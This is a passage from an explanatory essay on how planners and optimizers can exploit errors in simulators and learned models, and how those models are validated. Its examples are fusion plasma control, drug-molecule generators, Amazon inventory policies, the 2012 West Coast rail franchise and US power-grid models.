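| Heated plasma in a shape proposed for the ITER reactor | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| "Negative triangularity", a reversed D shape | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several points | 0.50 | 0.65 |

In a sixth experiment, the controller held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds planned.

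These errors are measured from the target, not from the simulated run, so they show that the controllers worked but not how much performance fell between the simulator and the machine. If the controllers had exploited the simulator on the scale seen in Doom, they would have missed their targets, but a smaller loss could go unnoticed. The paper mentions steady errors in some quantities, including how tall the plasma was. Degrave and colleagues suggest a controller with memory as a remedy, but warn that it might adapt too closely to the simulator.

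The shape measurements also share an assumption with the simulator. No sensor measures the plasma's boundary directly, so after each run the team inferred it from magnetic readings using a program called LIUQE, which is based on the same assumed balance of forces as FGE. The inferred boundary typically matches one drawn from camera images to within 1 cm, so the errors of 0.65 and 0.75 cm are smaller than the uncertainty in the boundary's true position.

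The people who built the simulator, ran the machine and measured the result overlapped. Jean-Marc Moret, first author of the article describing LIUQE, also co-wrote the TCV paper. The overlap matters less than it would in a purely simulated test, because a real plasma that hits the wall is hard to overlook.

No person can review 10,000 commands a second, so any human veto has to come before the run. A conventional controller formed each plasma and handed control to the network at a set time. Degrave and colleagues don't guarantee that the network will avoid disruptions, in which control of the plasma is suddenly lost. For a tokamak that can't tolerate some kinds of disruption, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an automatic interlock.

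### TORAX and the search for fusion power

Predicting fusion power requires modelling the heat and current flows that FGE leaves out. *TORAX* (Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source simulator, written at Google DeepMind, that includes them. It calculates how the temperatures, density and current change between the centre of the plasma and its edge. Conventional programs can take hours or days to do this. TORAX can use learned emulators for the slowest parts, such as turbulence, and it provides gradients that a planner can use to improve its plan, as Sommer and Schilling's planner did with the cube.

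Citrin and colleagues verified TORAX against an older program, RAPTOR, and the two programs' predicted temperatures and other profiles agreed. This is good evidence that TORAX solves its equations correctly, but it does not show whether a real plasma behaves as the equations predict. In the 2024 version, users had to supply the temperatures and density at the plasma's edge.

The plasma's edge matters for SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts. CFS wants SPARC to produce more fusion energy than it takes to sustain the plasma. Shankland (2026), in the company blog post *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, describes two ways to get there. CFS could run the magnets at full strength with the plasma in a calmer state called L-mode, or at lower strength in H-mode, where the edge stays hotter and the pressure is higher.

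*TokaGrad* (2026) introduces a newer simulator whose results were consistent with TORAX's in L-mode. The paper compares the two only in that mode because TORAX lacked an equivalent treatment of the switch to H-mode and of the plasma's edge. A planner that used TORAX to choose between CFS's two routes could therefore depend a good deal on how someone had set up the edge.

Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) announced a partnership with CFS, which it says already uses TORAX every day. The two companies began working together four years earlier, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). They plan to run millions of virtual experiments before SPARC starts up. Google DeepMind's AI agents will use reinforcement learning or AlphaEvolve, a program that repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, to search for the settings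 that produce the most fusion power within the machine's limits.

This gives a planner much more room to exploit the model's errors than the TCV task did. There is no target to match, so a pulse (one run of the machine) looks better the more the model overstates its performance. In the earlier table, the highest error among a million independent estimates was almost five standard deviations. Similar pulses share many errors, so the real overstatement should be smaller, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how TORAX's errors vary between pulses. The agents can also search for robust pulses instead of the most powerful ones, which should help if the robustness test covers the errors TORAX actually makes.

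In 2025, Google DeepMind still described validating TORAX against past tokamak data as future work. It also planned to calibrate TORAX with such data. The team will need to keep some pulses out of the calibration, since a model adjusted to fit a pulse will predict that pulse well. Even then, the data will come from other machines, and the most promising settings for SPARC may be unlike any those machines have run.

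CFS has some protection against a model that overestimates SPARC's performance. It designed SPARC to produce more than ten times the energy needed to heat the plasma, but its first goal is only to produce more than the heating requires, so it could reach that goal even if a prediction were far too high. The company also plans to start with a simple low-power plasma and increase the power gradually, so early pulses can reveal errors before the most demanding ones. Shankland writes for CFS, and Google has invested in it, so both accounts of the project come from interested parties. But TORAX's code is public, and outsiders can test it without permission from either company.

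### A model that changes between pulses

In October 2026, the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) named a CFS-led digital twin of SPARC among 12 projects sharing $159 million. CFS was already developing a twin with the chip company Nvidia and the engineering group Siemens. Nuclear News' *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin* (2026) lists quick comparison of experimental results with simulations as one of that twin's purposes.

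The newly funded twin would predict a whole pulse in under 20 minutes, fast enough to help set up the next one. Antipov (2026) reports in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* that the twin will combine detailed physics programs with emulators trained on their results. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and four national laboratories are among the partners. SPARC was still under construction in October, and the partners plan to test their methods on an existing tokamak first.

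After each pulse, the twin is supposed to compare its prediction with the machine's readings and take the differences into account. These comparisons would be very useful because they test the model on plans that people chose with its help. But if the model changes after every pulse, a reviewer may have only minutes to check the new version. CFS would need limits on the machine that don't depend on the twin, and perhaps a rule that large changes to the model wait for a proper review.

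Recording each prediction before the pulse would also help, so that nobody can adjust the model afterwards and count the result as a success. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025), by a team from MIT, EPFL and CFS, applied this practice to shutting down a plasma safely.

Federico Felici and Jonas Buchli, who co-wrote the 2022 TCV paper, have since founded Fusionality. According to Pixel Magazine's *Ex-DeepMind criam Lego digital para domar reactores de fusão* (2026), the company will sell control systems and simulation environments to fusion companies. Like the public agency with the self-driving shuttle, a customer who buys both will need some evidence that doesn't come from the vendor's simulator.

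### Molecule generators and predictors they never saw

Drug design doesn't allow the constant correction that a tokamak controller can make thousands of times a second, because a chemist can't adjust a molecule while testing it. In computer-aided drug design, a generator proposes molecules and a learned predictor estimates whether each one would act on a chosen protein. The predictor is a world model for a single action, making and testing a given molecule. The generator is the planner, and it changes its proposals to raise the predicted score.

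Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, wanted to know whether generators exploit quirks of the predictor. They took records of molecules tested against three proteins, EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2, from the public database ChEMBL. For each protein, they split the records into two halves with the same share of active molecules and trained three predictors:

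- The optimization predictor learned from one half, and the generator tried to raise its score.
- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the other half.

Each predictor was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that classified a molecule as active. The generator had no access to the control scores. If it found molecules with features that make a drug active, all three scores should rise. If only the optimization score rises, the generator may have found features that raise the score only because of quirks in that predictor.

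Renz and colleagues tried three kinds of generator. The optimization score rose as each one ran, while the control scores ended lower on average and sometimes fell. They concluded that the generators were exploiting biases in the particular predictor and its training data, and suggested stopping a generator once the control scores stop rising. That requires setting aside part of the data for the control, which makes the main predictor worse when data are scarce.

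### The dispute over the result

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, argued that the predictors had given different predictions from the start. The datasets held only 667 to 842 molecules each. For EGFR, 40 were active, so each half of the dataset contained about 20 of the active molecules the predictor was meant to recognise.

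To test this, Langevin and colleagues at the drug company Sanofi and Paris universities set aside a tenth of each dataset before training. They added close chemical variants of these molecules to smooth the statistics, then compared the predictors' scores. The predictors disagreed even though no generator had produced any of these molecules. For EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimization scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2. A generator that found only ordinary molecules with high optimization scores would therefore also show a large gap between the two scores.

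They then used the molecules they had set aside to calculate a 95% range of expected control scores for each level of optimization score. The control scores in the generators' runs did not fall below these ranges, so the original disagreement could account for the gap. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out exploitation, but their discussion still attributes the gap to the original disagreement and not to exploitation. The method also has little data to draw on when a generated molecule's optimization score is higher than that of any molecule set aside.

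In a second experiment, they built two tasks on which the predictors agreed beforehand. For JAK2, they made the random forests less sensitive to individual molecules. For another protein, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. The same three generators then produced no major gap between the scores.

This supports their explanation but is not a clean test of it. They also started the generators from the molecules they had set aside, whereas Renz and colleagues used a random selection from ChEMBL. Starting closer to the training data could by itself have kept the generators among molecules on which the predictors are accurate. Pairing similar molecules also makes the data control less independent, because it is trained on near-copies of the optimization predictor's training molecules and may make the same mistakes.

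The two groups disagree partly about what counts as exploitation. Anyone who picks the molecules that one noisy predictor scores highest should expect a second predictor to score them lower, even if the molecules come from an existing list. This is the optimizer's curse, and Langevin and colleagues found such a gap without running a generator. If exploitation means choosing something because the model is wrong about it, a generator that pursues these scores is still exploiting the predictor, even if its molecules look ordinary.

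Langevin and colleagues are probably right about the remedy, though. If two predictors trained on equally good data give different answers about which molecules are best, a better search won't help much. A drug company should first compare its predictors on molecules it has set aside, and collect more data if their predictions differ.

Both studies compared predictors with other predictors, and neither made the molecules to test whether they worked. Agreement between predictors can also be misleading. On the ALDH1 task, where the scores agreed well, one generator produced structures that Langevin and colleagues call highly unlike drugs, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. The control predictors' scores did not reveal the problem because these predictors, too, were trained only to predict activity.

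Drug researchers still treat "reward hacking" as an open problem. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a 2025 review, uses that term and adds that it is also difficult to capture activity, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis in one score. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, from May 2026, rates molecule generation as medium to high risk and choosing doses for clinical trials as high risk, with stricter validation for dose selection. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, published a month later, proposes six layers of evidence, from whether a molecule is chemically correct to whether it is ready to move towards use in patients.

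### What a real test costs

A TCV run tests a controller in about a second and produces thousands of readings from each sensor. If the controller misses its target, the team can see when it went wrong and try a revised version. The main drawbacks are the time used on a shared machine and the risk of a disruption. On SPARC the risk is greater, because at full power the plasma will release intense heat onto a small area of the wall. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) reports that it had raised $4 billion in total by July 2026. That money is for the whole company, but it gives an idea of how much depends on keeping SPARC, its first machine, intact.

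A failed compound in a laboratory dish does far less damage, but the chemist's work on it is lost. The chemist has to find a way to make the molecule, which may be impossible, then make, purify and test it. Testing one molecule reveals little about the others the generator proposed. Even a molecule that acts on the right protein may be unsafe, or may break down before it reaches its target in the body.

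Each test takes so much work that a laboratory can make only a small fraction of the molecules a generator proposes. Making only the highest-scoring ones shows how often those fail, but not whether the score helped in choosing them. To find out, the laboratory should also make some lower-scoring molecules and test them in the same way, preferably without telling the testers which are which. If both groups succeed equally often, the predictor isn't helping, even if it agrees well with its controls.

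A chemist can also reject a generated molecule on sight, before anyone spends money on it, if it has an obvious flaw such as a long chain of sulphur atoms. A tokamak operator can't really judge a list of coil voltages by looking at it, and so depends much more on the simulator before the run and the interlock during it.

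## Inventory planning at Amazon and rail franchising in Britain

Amazon's staff built a simulator for stock orders, tested the resulting policy on live products and reported the results themselves. An online retailer can try a new ordering policy on a few thousand products and lose little if it fails, but a government can't test a rail franchise this way. Britain's Department for Transport used a model to decide how much financial security a rail operator should put up, and the failure of that process in 2012 led to rules for models across government.

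### A simulator that replays the past

Every week, Amazon has to decide how many units of each product to order. If it orders too few, customers buy elsewhere, and if it orders too many, it has paid for stock that sits in a warehouse. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to make these decisions. The network's reward was the revenue from sales minus the cost of new stock, with later weeks counting for less.

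The network trained in a simulator built from company records. For each product, the simulator replays past demand, prices, purchase costs and supplier delays while the network places its own orders. The simulator calculates stock by adding deliveries and subtracting sales, which can't exceed the units available. Most of this world model is therefore past records and simple arithmetic.

The records don't show how many more people would have bought a product after it sold out. Madeka and colleagues estimated this from visits to the product's web page. If 5% of visits normally lead to a sale and the page of a sold-out kettle gets 200 visits, the method adds 10 kettles to that week's demand. For supplier delays, the team sampled from a forecast, since the records may not include a delay for a week when nobody placed an order.

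Replay has an important advantage over the learned game of Doom. If orders don't affect the replayed quantities, a product's history is a fair test of any ordering policy, however unusual. Suppose there are n products, N candidate policies and T weeks, and a product's weekly reward always lies within a range of width R. Madeka and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average reward per product in replay is within

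T × R × √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

of its true expected value, for every candidate policy at once.

Their dataset had 80,000 products. With δ at 0.05, the bound is 0.6% of T × R for ten policies and 1.0% for a million, so trying many more policies only slightly increases the possible error from the optimizer's curse. But the proof treats products as independent, and a good Christmas raises demand for thousands of them at once. The best-selling products also determine R, so even 1% of T × R may be larger than the real difference between two policies.

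### When an order changes the supplier's delay

Replay fails if the new orders would have changed the history. Suppose a shop sells 100 kettles a week at £30 each. It has 100 in stock, and has always ordered 100 a week and received them a week later. The supplier normally charges £20 a kettle but is charging £19 this week. The shop can order 100 a week for four weeks, starting now, or it can order all 400 now.

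In replay, the 400 kettles arrive after a week because that is the recorded delay. In reality, the supplier needs three weeks to make so many. The shop has nothing to sell for two weeks and loses 200 sales. Over five weeks, counting unsold kettles at £20 each, the profits are:

| Plan | Profit in replay | Real profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four weekly orders of 100 | £7,100 | £7,100 |
| One order of 400 | £7,400 | £5,400 |

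A planner trained in replay learns to place the big order of 400 kettles. More records of 100-kettle orders wouldn't help, because none of them shows how long an order of 400 takes.

Madeka and colleagues state that they assume orders have no influence on demand, delays, prices or costs. They make a decent argument that this holds for prices, because a retailer that matches its competitors' prices doesn't really choose its own. They also note that their simulator set no limit on the size of an order and assumed that suppliers deliver every order in full. They warn that such gaps could wipe out a policy's apparent advantage, and suggest constantly recalibrating the simulator against reality.

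Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, kept the replay of demand and prices but added a learned model of deliveries. The model predicts from an order's size how many units will arrive in each following week. An order for 100 units may bring only 75, or arrive in several shipments. For some products, the predicted share that arrives falls as the order grows, so the network can learn that a big order may not arrive in full. The mathematics still treats a supplier's capacity as independent of Amazon's earlier orders. That assumption fails again if a huge order in March uses up parts that the supplier needs in April.

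Products also compete for storage space and for the workers who unload lorries. Amazon has a separate demand history for each product but only one history of its capacity limits. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses many invented sequences of limits that resemble the real one. Its system beat older methods by up to 50% in simulation, but that advantage depends on how well the invented limits match those Amazon will face.

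### Three live trials

In the first trial, Madeka and colleagues randomly divided 10,000 products into two groups for 26 weeks. The network ordered stock for one group and Amazon's existing system ordered for the other. Andaz and colleagues report two more randomised trials, with a network trained on the learned delivery model. Each lasted several months and covered thousands of products in the US store. Their figures for all three, relative to the existing system, are:

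| | Trial 1 (original simulator) | Trial 2 (learned deliveries) | Trial 3 (learned deliveries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | No clear change | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | No clear change |
| Sales | No clear change | +3.4% | +1.8% |

Madeka and colleagues reported that stock fell by 12%, plus or minus 6 points, in the first trial. The two figures are compatible, but an outsider can't tell why they differ. The network also ordered more stock but held less, which is odd. This may be because suppliers left many orders unfilled and the network kept reordering.

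The gains in live trials were much smaller than the simulators predicted. On a scale where 100 is the reward available to someone who knows the future, the original network scored 79 in replay and the older ordering method 65. That is a gain of about 21%, but the live trial found no clear change in reward. The later network earned 18% more than a standard baseline in simulation, compared with gains of 3.5% and 2.7% in the live trials. The comparison is rough, because the products and dates differ and Amazon's existing system may be better than the simulated baselines.

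Andaz and colleagues also used the third trial to compare the delivery model's accuracy on the network's orders with its accuracy on the existing system's orders. One of the 25 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, which is about what chance would produce. This is good evidence that the network's orders weren't leading to situations where the delivery model is inaccurate. The model's predictions of total arrivals seemed less accurate than in the earlier tests, but this was true for both groups of products, so the cause was probably the model's age.

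A trial on a few thousand products can't show what would happen if the network placed all of Amazon's orders. Suppliers may absorb larger orders for a few products but take longer to deliver if orders grow across all of them, so the assumption behind replay could hold throughout a trial and fail after the launch.

### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can check the proofs and rebuild the training method. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on synthetic data and found that it did very well with many independent product histories but overfitted when there were few. Outsiders cannot check Amazon's simulator or trials in the same way because the sales and supplier records are private.

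Even the choice of statistical method can affect whether a policy is launched. *Towards Optimal Estimators for Randomized Control Trials* (2026) compares ways of estimating a policy's effect in Amazon's supply-chain trials. The method with the smallest average squared error limits the influence of extreme values, but it led to worse launch decisions than a plain difference between the two groups' averages.

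Amazon's own staff also decide whether to launch a policy or withdraw it. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) proposes a way to make these decisions more consistent. Decision-makers first state their trade-offs, such as how much extra investment a dollar of profit is worth. The method then combines the new trial's results with those of earlier trials, much as Smith and Winkler's correction pulls a surprising estimate towards the average. It recommends the option with the lower expected loss. Ng and Imbens note that a change in buying takes weeks to affect revenue, so a bad policy can run for some time before its effects show up in the revenue figures.

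In-house checking seems reasonable for Amazon because it pays for most of its own mistakes. But erratic orders can also hurt its suppliers, who have no say over the model.

Alibaba has gone beyond a trial, and by October 2025 a neural network was ordering stock for every product on Tmall, one of its shopping platforms, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Xie and colleagues, some of whom work at Alibaba, chose a much simpler simulator than Andaz and colleagues did, with a fixed delivery delay. In their experience, easier training outweighs the lost realism, although they acknowledge that the policy could run short of stock if delays vary a lot. They cite the deployment's success as evidence that the simulator is good enough, but omit many details for commercial reasons.

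### The West Coast competition

In Britain, train companies competed for franchises, contracts to run the trains on a route. The 2012 competition for the West Coast Main Line introduced a new way of sharing risk. Mondaq's *InterCity West Coast report of the Laidlaw inquiry* explains that the operator's annual payment would vary with Britain's gross domestic product, so that a recession would hurt the operator less. If the Department for Transport thought a bidder might still go bust, it required a subordinated loan facility, money the operator would forfeit if it walked away. Such competitions tend to favour the bidder with the most optimistic forecast, and the loan gave bidders a reason to be careful.

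To set the size of the loan, officials had to predict how badly a weak economy would damage an operator's finances. They used the GDP Resilience Model, which had been built for another purpose and so needed to be validated again, and a "Ready Reckoner" that converted the model's results into a loan requirement.

The calculation depended heavily on elasticity, the percentage by which rail revenue changes when GDP changes by 1%. A diagram in the appendices to *The Laidlaw Inquiry Report* shows that the GDP Resilience Model used an elasticity of 1.4, while the adjustments to bids for risk used 1.8, from an older edition of the rail industry's forecasting handbook. If GDP turned out 5% lower than forecast, an operator expecting £1 billion of revenue would lose £70 million with an elasticity of 1.4 and £90 million with 1.8. The franchise agreement contained a third figure, 1.25, which corresponded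 to the model's 1.4, so anyone checking the loan had to know where each figure applied.

The department chose FirstGroup over Virgin, which was already running the trains. The transport secretary, Patrick McLoughlin, cancelled the competition on 3 October 2012 because of "significant technical flaws". Virgin later received a two-year extension. The opposition's transport spokeswoman, Maria Eagle, told the Financial Times (2012) that the affair had cost taxpayers "tens of millions of pounds". She had a political interest in a high figure, and the government's auditors left the costs to a later report.

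### Who knew about the problem

McLoughlin asked Sam Laidlaw, the lead non-executive member of the department's own board, to investigate. Laidlaw gave his initial findings within the month in *The Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), and the department removed commercially sensitive passages before publication. The National Audit Office, which is outside the department, examined the same evidence in *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012). It found unclear responsibilities, stretched resources, ineffective governance and inadequate quality assurance, but did not comment on how large the loan should have been.

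Laidlaw found that the department knew its method of setting the loan lacked transparency. It went ahead anyway and accepted the risk of a legal challenge, as Local Government Lawyer's *DfT was aware of risk of legal challenge over West Coast franchise* reports. Bidders had too little information to predict the size of the loan, so they couldn't easily have caught a mistake.

Forster (2012), in *DfT's reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story*, considers the most damaging finding to be that some officials hid their concerns from senior managers and ministers. The rail minister, Theresa Villiers, approved the award without knowing how officials had calculated the loan. She could have stopped the model's use but lacked the information that might have led her to. When the Department for Transport announced Laidlaw's final report, the remedies it listed included a single director general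 for all rail policy and franchising.

Laidlaw also criticised the decision to introduce the new risk-sharing system on such a complicated franchise. Starting with a smaller route would have been the closest equivalent to Amazon's trials, although there might not have been a recession to test the system.

### The Macpherson review and the register of models

Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then led a review of models across government. His team asked every department to list its business-critical models, meaning those where an error could seriously affect money, operations, the law or the department's reputation. Departments had to record the checks on each model, such as peer review, audit and version control. The review identified 484 models, according to Government Business' *Making savings through smart forecasting*. Banks keep similar inventories of their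 models.

Macpherson's final report, HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance*, appeared in March 2013 and cited the West Coast case as a reason for the work. It found good practice in places but too much variation between departments. The first of its eight recommendations was that every business-critical model should have appropriate quality assurance, as listed in HM Treasury's follow-up a year later, *Review of quality assurance of government analytical models*.

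Compliance has been patchy. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 business-critical models on departments' central registers. Auditors found six different definitions of "business-critical", so the increase from 484 doesn't show that government's reliance on models doubled. Only nine of the 17 departments surveyed had published a register. Of the 75 models the auditors sampled, 45 had no public information about them, so outsiders couldn't know they existed, let alone question them.

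These figures concern disclosure more than accuracy. Auditors can test a model itself by rebuilding it. The National Audit Office's *What makes a super model* describes how auditors did this with one department's model, using the copy to automate checks and see how the results changed with different inputs. Rebuilding a model is a good way to catch coding mistakes, but the copy will contain any bad assumption that the auditors don't question.

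### The AQuA Book and its advice on AI

The Treasury published the first edition of the Aqua Book, its guide to quality assurance, in 2015. The current edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), which divides responsibility between four roles:

- The commissioner asks for the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose.
- The analyst designs it, carries it out and tests it.
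- The assurer reviews the analyst's tests, adds others if necessary and reports to the approver.
- The approver, sometimes called the senior responsible officer, scrutinises the work of both.

A team can fill a role, but one person must be accountable for it. In a small project one person may hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. Above these roles, each department's accounting officer is accountable for having proper assurance processes.

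A separate assurer on the West Coast project would have had a formal way to raise concerns about the loan with someone senior. That helps only if the assurer feels free to use it and the approver passes the concerns on to the minister. Even a separate assurer can be a colleague of the analyst, although the guidance recommends more separation for complex or risky work, up to an external audit.

The guidance on reusing old work is surprisingly mild, given this history. Reuse "may require" validation and verification to confirm that the original method and data suit the new task. Elsewhere, the book requires assurance for all analysis and defines validation as a check that analysis suits its intended use. These rules give an assurer grounds to insist on checking a reused model, but one in a hurry could read "may require" as permission to skip the check.

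Checks still miss errors, as when the Department for Education's quality assurance didn't catch a mistake in its school funding allocations for 2024–25. The department then commissioned and published an independent review, which praised the team for taking responsibility.

The 2025 edition adds guidance on "black box" models, whose inner workings people can't see or easily understand. It puts most AI in this category, along with proprietary models whose owners keep the details secret. It says departments should assess these models' risks as they would for other models but rely more on experts to check the outputs. Analysts should consider keeping some data back for a final test, adding automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and deciding in advance when to retrain the model. They should also consider outside review and referral to an ethics committee.

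This is sensible advice for a model that makes predictions for people to read. If a department lets a planner search the model for the best-scoring policy, the assurer would also need to test the model on the planner's choices, as Andaz and colleagues did with Amazon's deliveries.

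## Electricity grid models and mandatory validation

The AQuA Book is guidance and sets no fines for a department that skips a check, but in the United States a power company can face a penalty for failing to check its part of the electricity grid's model. Regulators developed this requirement gradually, after a large blackout in 1996 and a series of smaller failures since 2016 in which the real grid behaved differently from the model.

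### How software plans around a network model

A grid operator has to match supply to demand from moment to moment without overloading any line. Dispatch software chooses how much each power station should produce. Suppose a city needs 1,000 MW. Power costs $20 per megawatt-hour from a distant dam and $60 from a local gas plant, and the line from the dam can safely carry 600 MW. The cheapest plan takes 600 MW from the dam and 400 MW from the gas plant, and costs $36,000 an hour. If engineers raise the line's limit to 700 MW, the cost falls to $32,000 an hour, and the software will use all 700 MW whenever the dam has enough water.

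The limit on how much power a long line may carry often depends on a stability study. Engineers simulate the seconds after a sudden fault, such as the loss of a large generator, and set the limit at a flow where the simulated grid still recovers. If the simulated grid recovers more easily than the real one, the limit will be too high. The dispatch software has no other information about stability, so it can send 700 MW down a line that can safely carry only 650 MW.

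*Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014) describes models being used in every part of the electricity business, from making minute-by-minute decisions to choosing which lines and power stations to build. Control rooms also automatically check whether the grid could survive the next fault, typically every five or ten minutes.

Several organisations each build part of the network model. A manufacturer usually writes the model of its own generator or inverter. The plant's owner adds the site's settings and sends the result to a transmission planner, who studies it together with the surrounding lines. Other organisations then merge the regional models into one for the whole interconnection, the area in which all generators are synchronised. Distribution companies supply data on small generators such as rooftop solar panels. Errors can enter at any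 step, and the people who use the final model may never have seen the plants it represents.

Most planning systems for electricity grids are conventional optimization programs, and learned ones are at an earlier stage. RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, has held public competitions since 2019 in which learned agents operate a simulated grid. The US operator PJM announced in 2025 that it would work with Google on AI tools to speed up applications to connect new power plants. In the European Union, a learned system that acts as a safety component in electricity supply counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

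### The blackout of August 1996

On 10 August 1996, the western grid was carrying large amounts of hydroelectric power from Canada and the Pacific Northwest south to California. At 3:42 p.m. a line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and short-circuited, and its power shifted to other lines. Five minutes later two more lines failed, and faulty protection equipment began to shut down 13 generators at the McNary power plant. Power started to surge back and forth between north and south about once every four seconds. The surges grew, and 75 seconds later the lines between Oregon and California disconnected. The grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

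Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, simulated these events. They worked for the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the Northwest. They began with the standard model, which the Western Systems Coordinating Council (WSCC), a voluntary body of utilities, had assembled from data that each utility supplied. In this simulation, the surges died away and the grid stayed up.

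The damping ratio, ζ, measures how quickly an oscillation dies away. Each swing is roughly exp(−2πζ) times as large as the one before, so swings shrink if ζ is positive and grow if it is negative. In a discussion printed with the paper, three engineers at the consultancy Powertech Labs gave the standard model's damping ratio as 8.1%, which makes each swing about 40% smaller than the last. The recordings from just before the break-up showed −7.62%, which makes each swing about 60% larger.

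The standard model also kept voltages steady when the real ones sagged, and its dip in frequency after the McNary failures was only 60% of the recorded one. Kosterev and colleagues made five changes before the simulation resembled the recordings:

1. They built a detailed model of the direct-current line from the Northwest to Los Angeles. The real line has two converters of different ages at each end, which respond differently when the voltage falls. The standard model had one at each end, with very simple controls.
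2. They added automatic generation control, the central signal that tells some power stations to make up a shortfall. On the day, most of the extra power came from dams on the upper Columbia River, which put more load on lines that were already under stress. Stability simulations usually left this signal out.
3. They stopped large steam plants from raising their output as soon as the frequency fell. A real boiler may take minutes to respond.
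4. They added the voltage controls and limits of power stations on the lower Columbia, some of which could give less support than the standard model assumed.
5. They changed the model of customers' demand to include electric motors, because air conditioners and irrigation pumps were running on a hot day.

After the first four changes, the simulated surges still died away more readily than the real ones. The fifth brought the simulated damping before the break-up to −6.35%, fairly close to the recorded −7.62%. A reviewer who checked only whether the software followed its specification would have missed all five problems, because they were simplifications that people had chosen or inherited.

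### Two models that fit the same blackout

The Powertech engineers found another way to reproduce the event besides the five changes. Their model included no motors and assumed that more of the demand draws constant power whatever the voltage. The direct-current line and the automatic generation control had only a minor role in it. The engineers concluded that adjusting stabilisers at three power plants in Southern California would have prevented the growing surges.

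Kosterev and colleagues replied that Powertech had picked a type of demand that produced the right surges, without considering what equipment customers had. They also objected that Powertech had changed a setting on the direct-current line without a physical reason. Based on their own studies, they favoured different remedies, including capacitors at several substations and new controls for the direct-current line. Both models reproduced the blackout, but planning software that searched for the best upgrade could therefore have recommended quite different equipment depending on which model it used.

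BPA's criterion seems better, since a model with realistic parts is more likely to be right about the next event. But BPA's analysis also had a weakness. Hauer and Dagle (1999), in *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events*, point out that the recording equipment could delay one channel by up to half a second relative to another. In the worst case, this would produce timing differences close to those BPA used as evidence about the direct-current line. Hauer and Dagle considered the line's role an open question.

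They also warn that a model fitted to one disturbance will very probably not match others accurately. They recommend fitting it to many disturbances, to planned tests and to the small fluctuations always present on a grid.

### Warnings before the blackout

A working group of utility engineers had spent six years comparing the western models with measurements. It found that surges between Canada and California sometimes died away much more slowly than the models predicted, and that the models overstated how well turbines respond. The council was slow to act on the group's recommendations. According to Hauer and Dagle, the models had led planners to overestimate the safety margin for heavy imports from Canada. Most engineers were watching for a faster kind of surge, which the models exaggerated.

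Hauer had helped lead that earlier work, so he had reason to stress that it was right. But Kosterev and colleagues accepted that the council had approved recommendations from its modelling groups but had not carried them out. The council relied on utilities to volunteer their experts, and the utilities were cutting staff as their industry prepared for competition.

After the blackout, the council began to require performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years. From 2006 its successor also accepted recordings of how a plant had responded to real disturbances. Owners who use recordings don't have to shut down a plant for testing, and the recordings cover conditions that a planned test may omit. Silverstein and colleagues, whose paper promotes the recording devices, report that in BPA's experience, 60–70% of the models owners supplied did not accurately predict their plants'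 behavior.

A good model can also reveal a fault in the plant. In 2009, BPA engineers noticed that generators at the Grand Coulee dam had responded to a surge differently from how their model predicted. They suspected that a stabiliser had stopped working, and the plant's operator confirmed it.

### Solar and wind plants with the wrong settings

Solar panels, batteries and most new wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. A conventional generator's response to changes on the grid depends heavily on the physics of a large spinning machine, while an inverter's depends much more on software settings. A technician can change these settings, and a software update can reset them to the factory defaults. Either change makes the plant's model out of date, even though the equipment looks the same.

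The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. In a report on an industry alert, NERC (2025) counted ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output. The losses totaled nearly 15,000 MW, about 10,000 MW of it between 2020 and 2024. Poor models and studies contributed to these events. Planners had not predicted them, and NERC could not reproduce them in its studies afterwards.

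NERC had asked plant owners in June 2024 for the settings on their equipment and for the models they had submitted. For 150 plants, it then compared the reported settings with the owner's model file and with the model of the whole interconnection. The table shows how often the values matched:

| Setting | Plant and owner's model file | Owner's file and interconnection-wide model | Plant and interconnection-wide model |
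|---|---|---|---|
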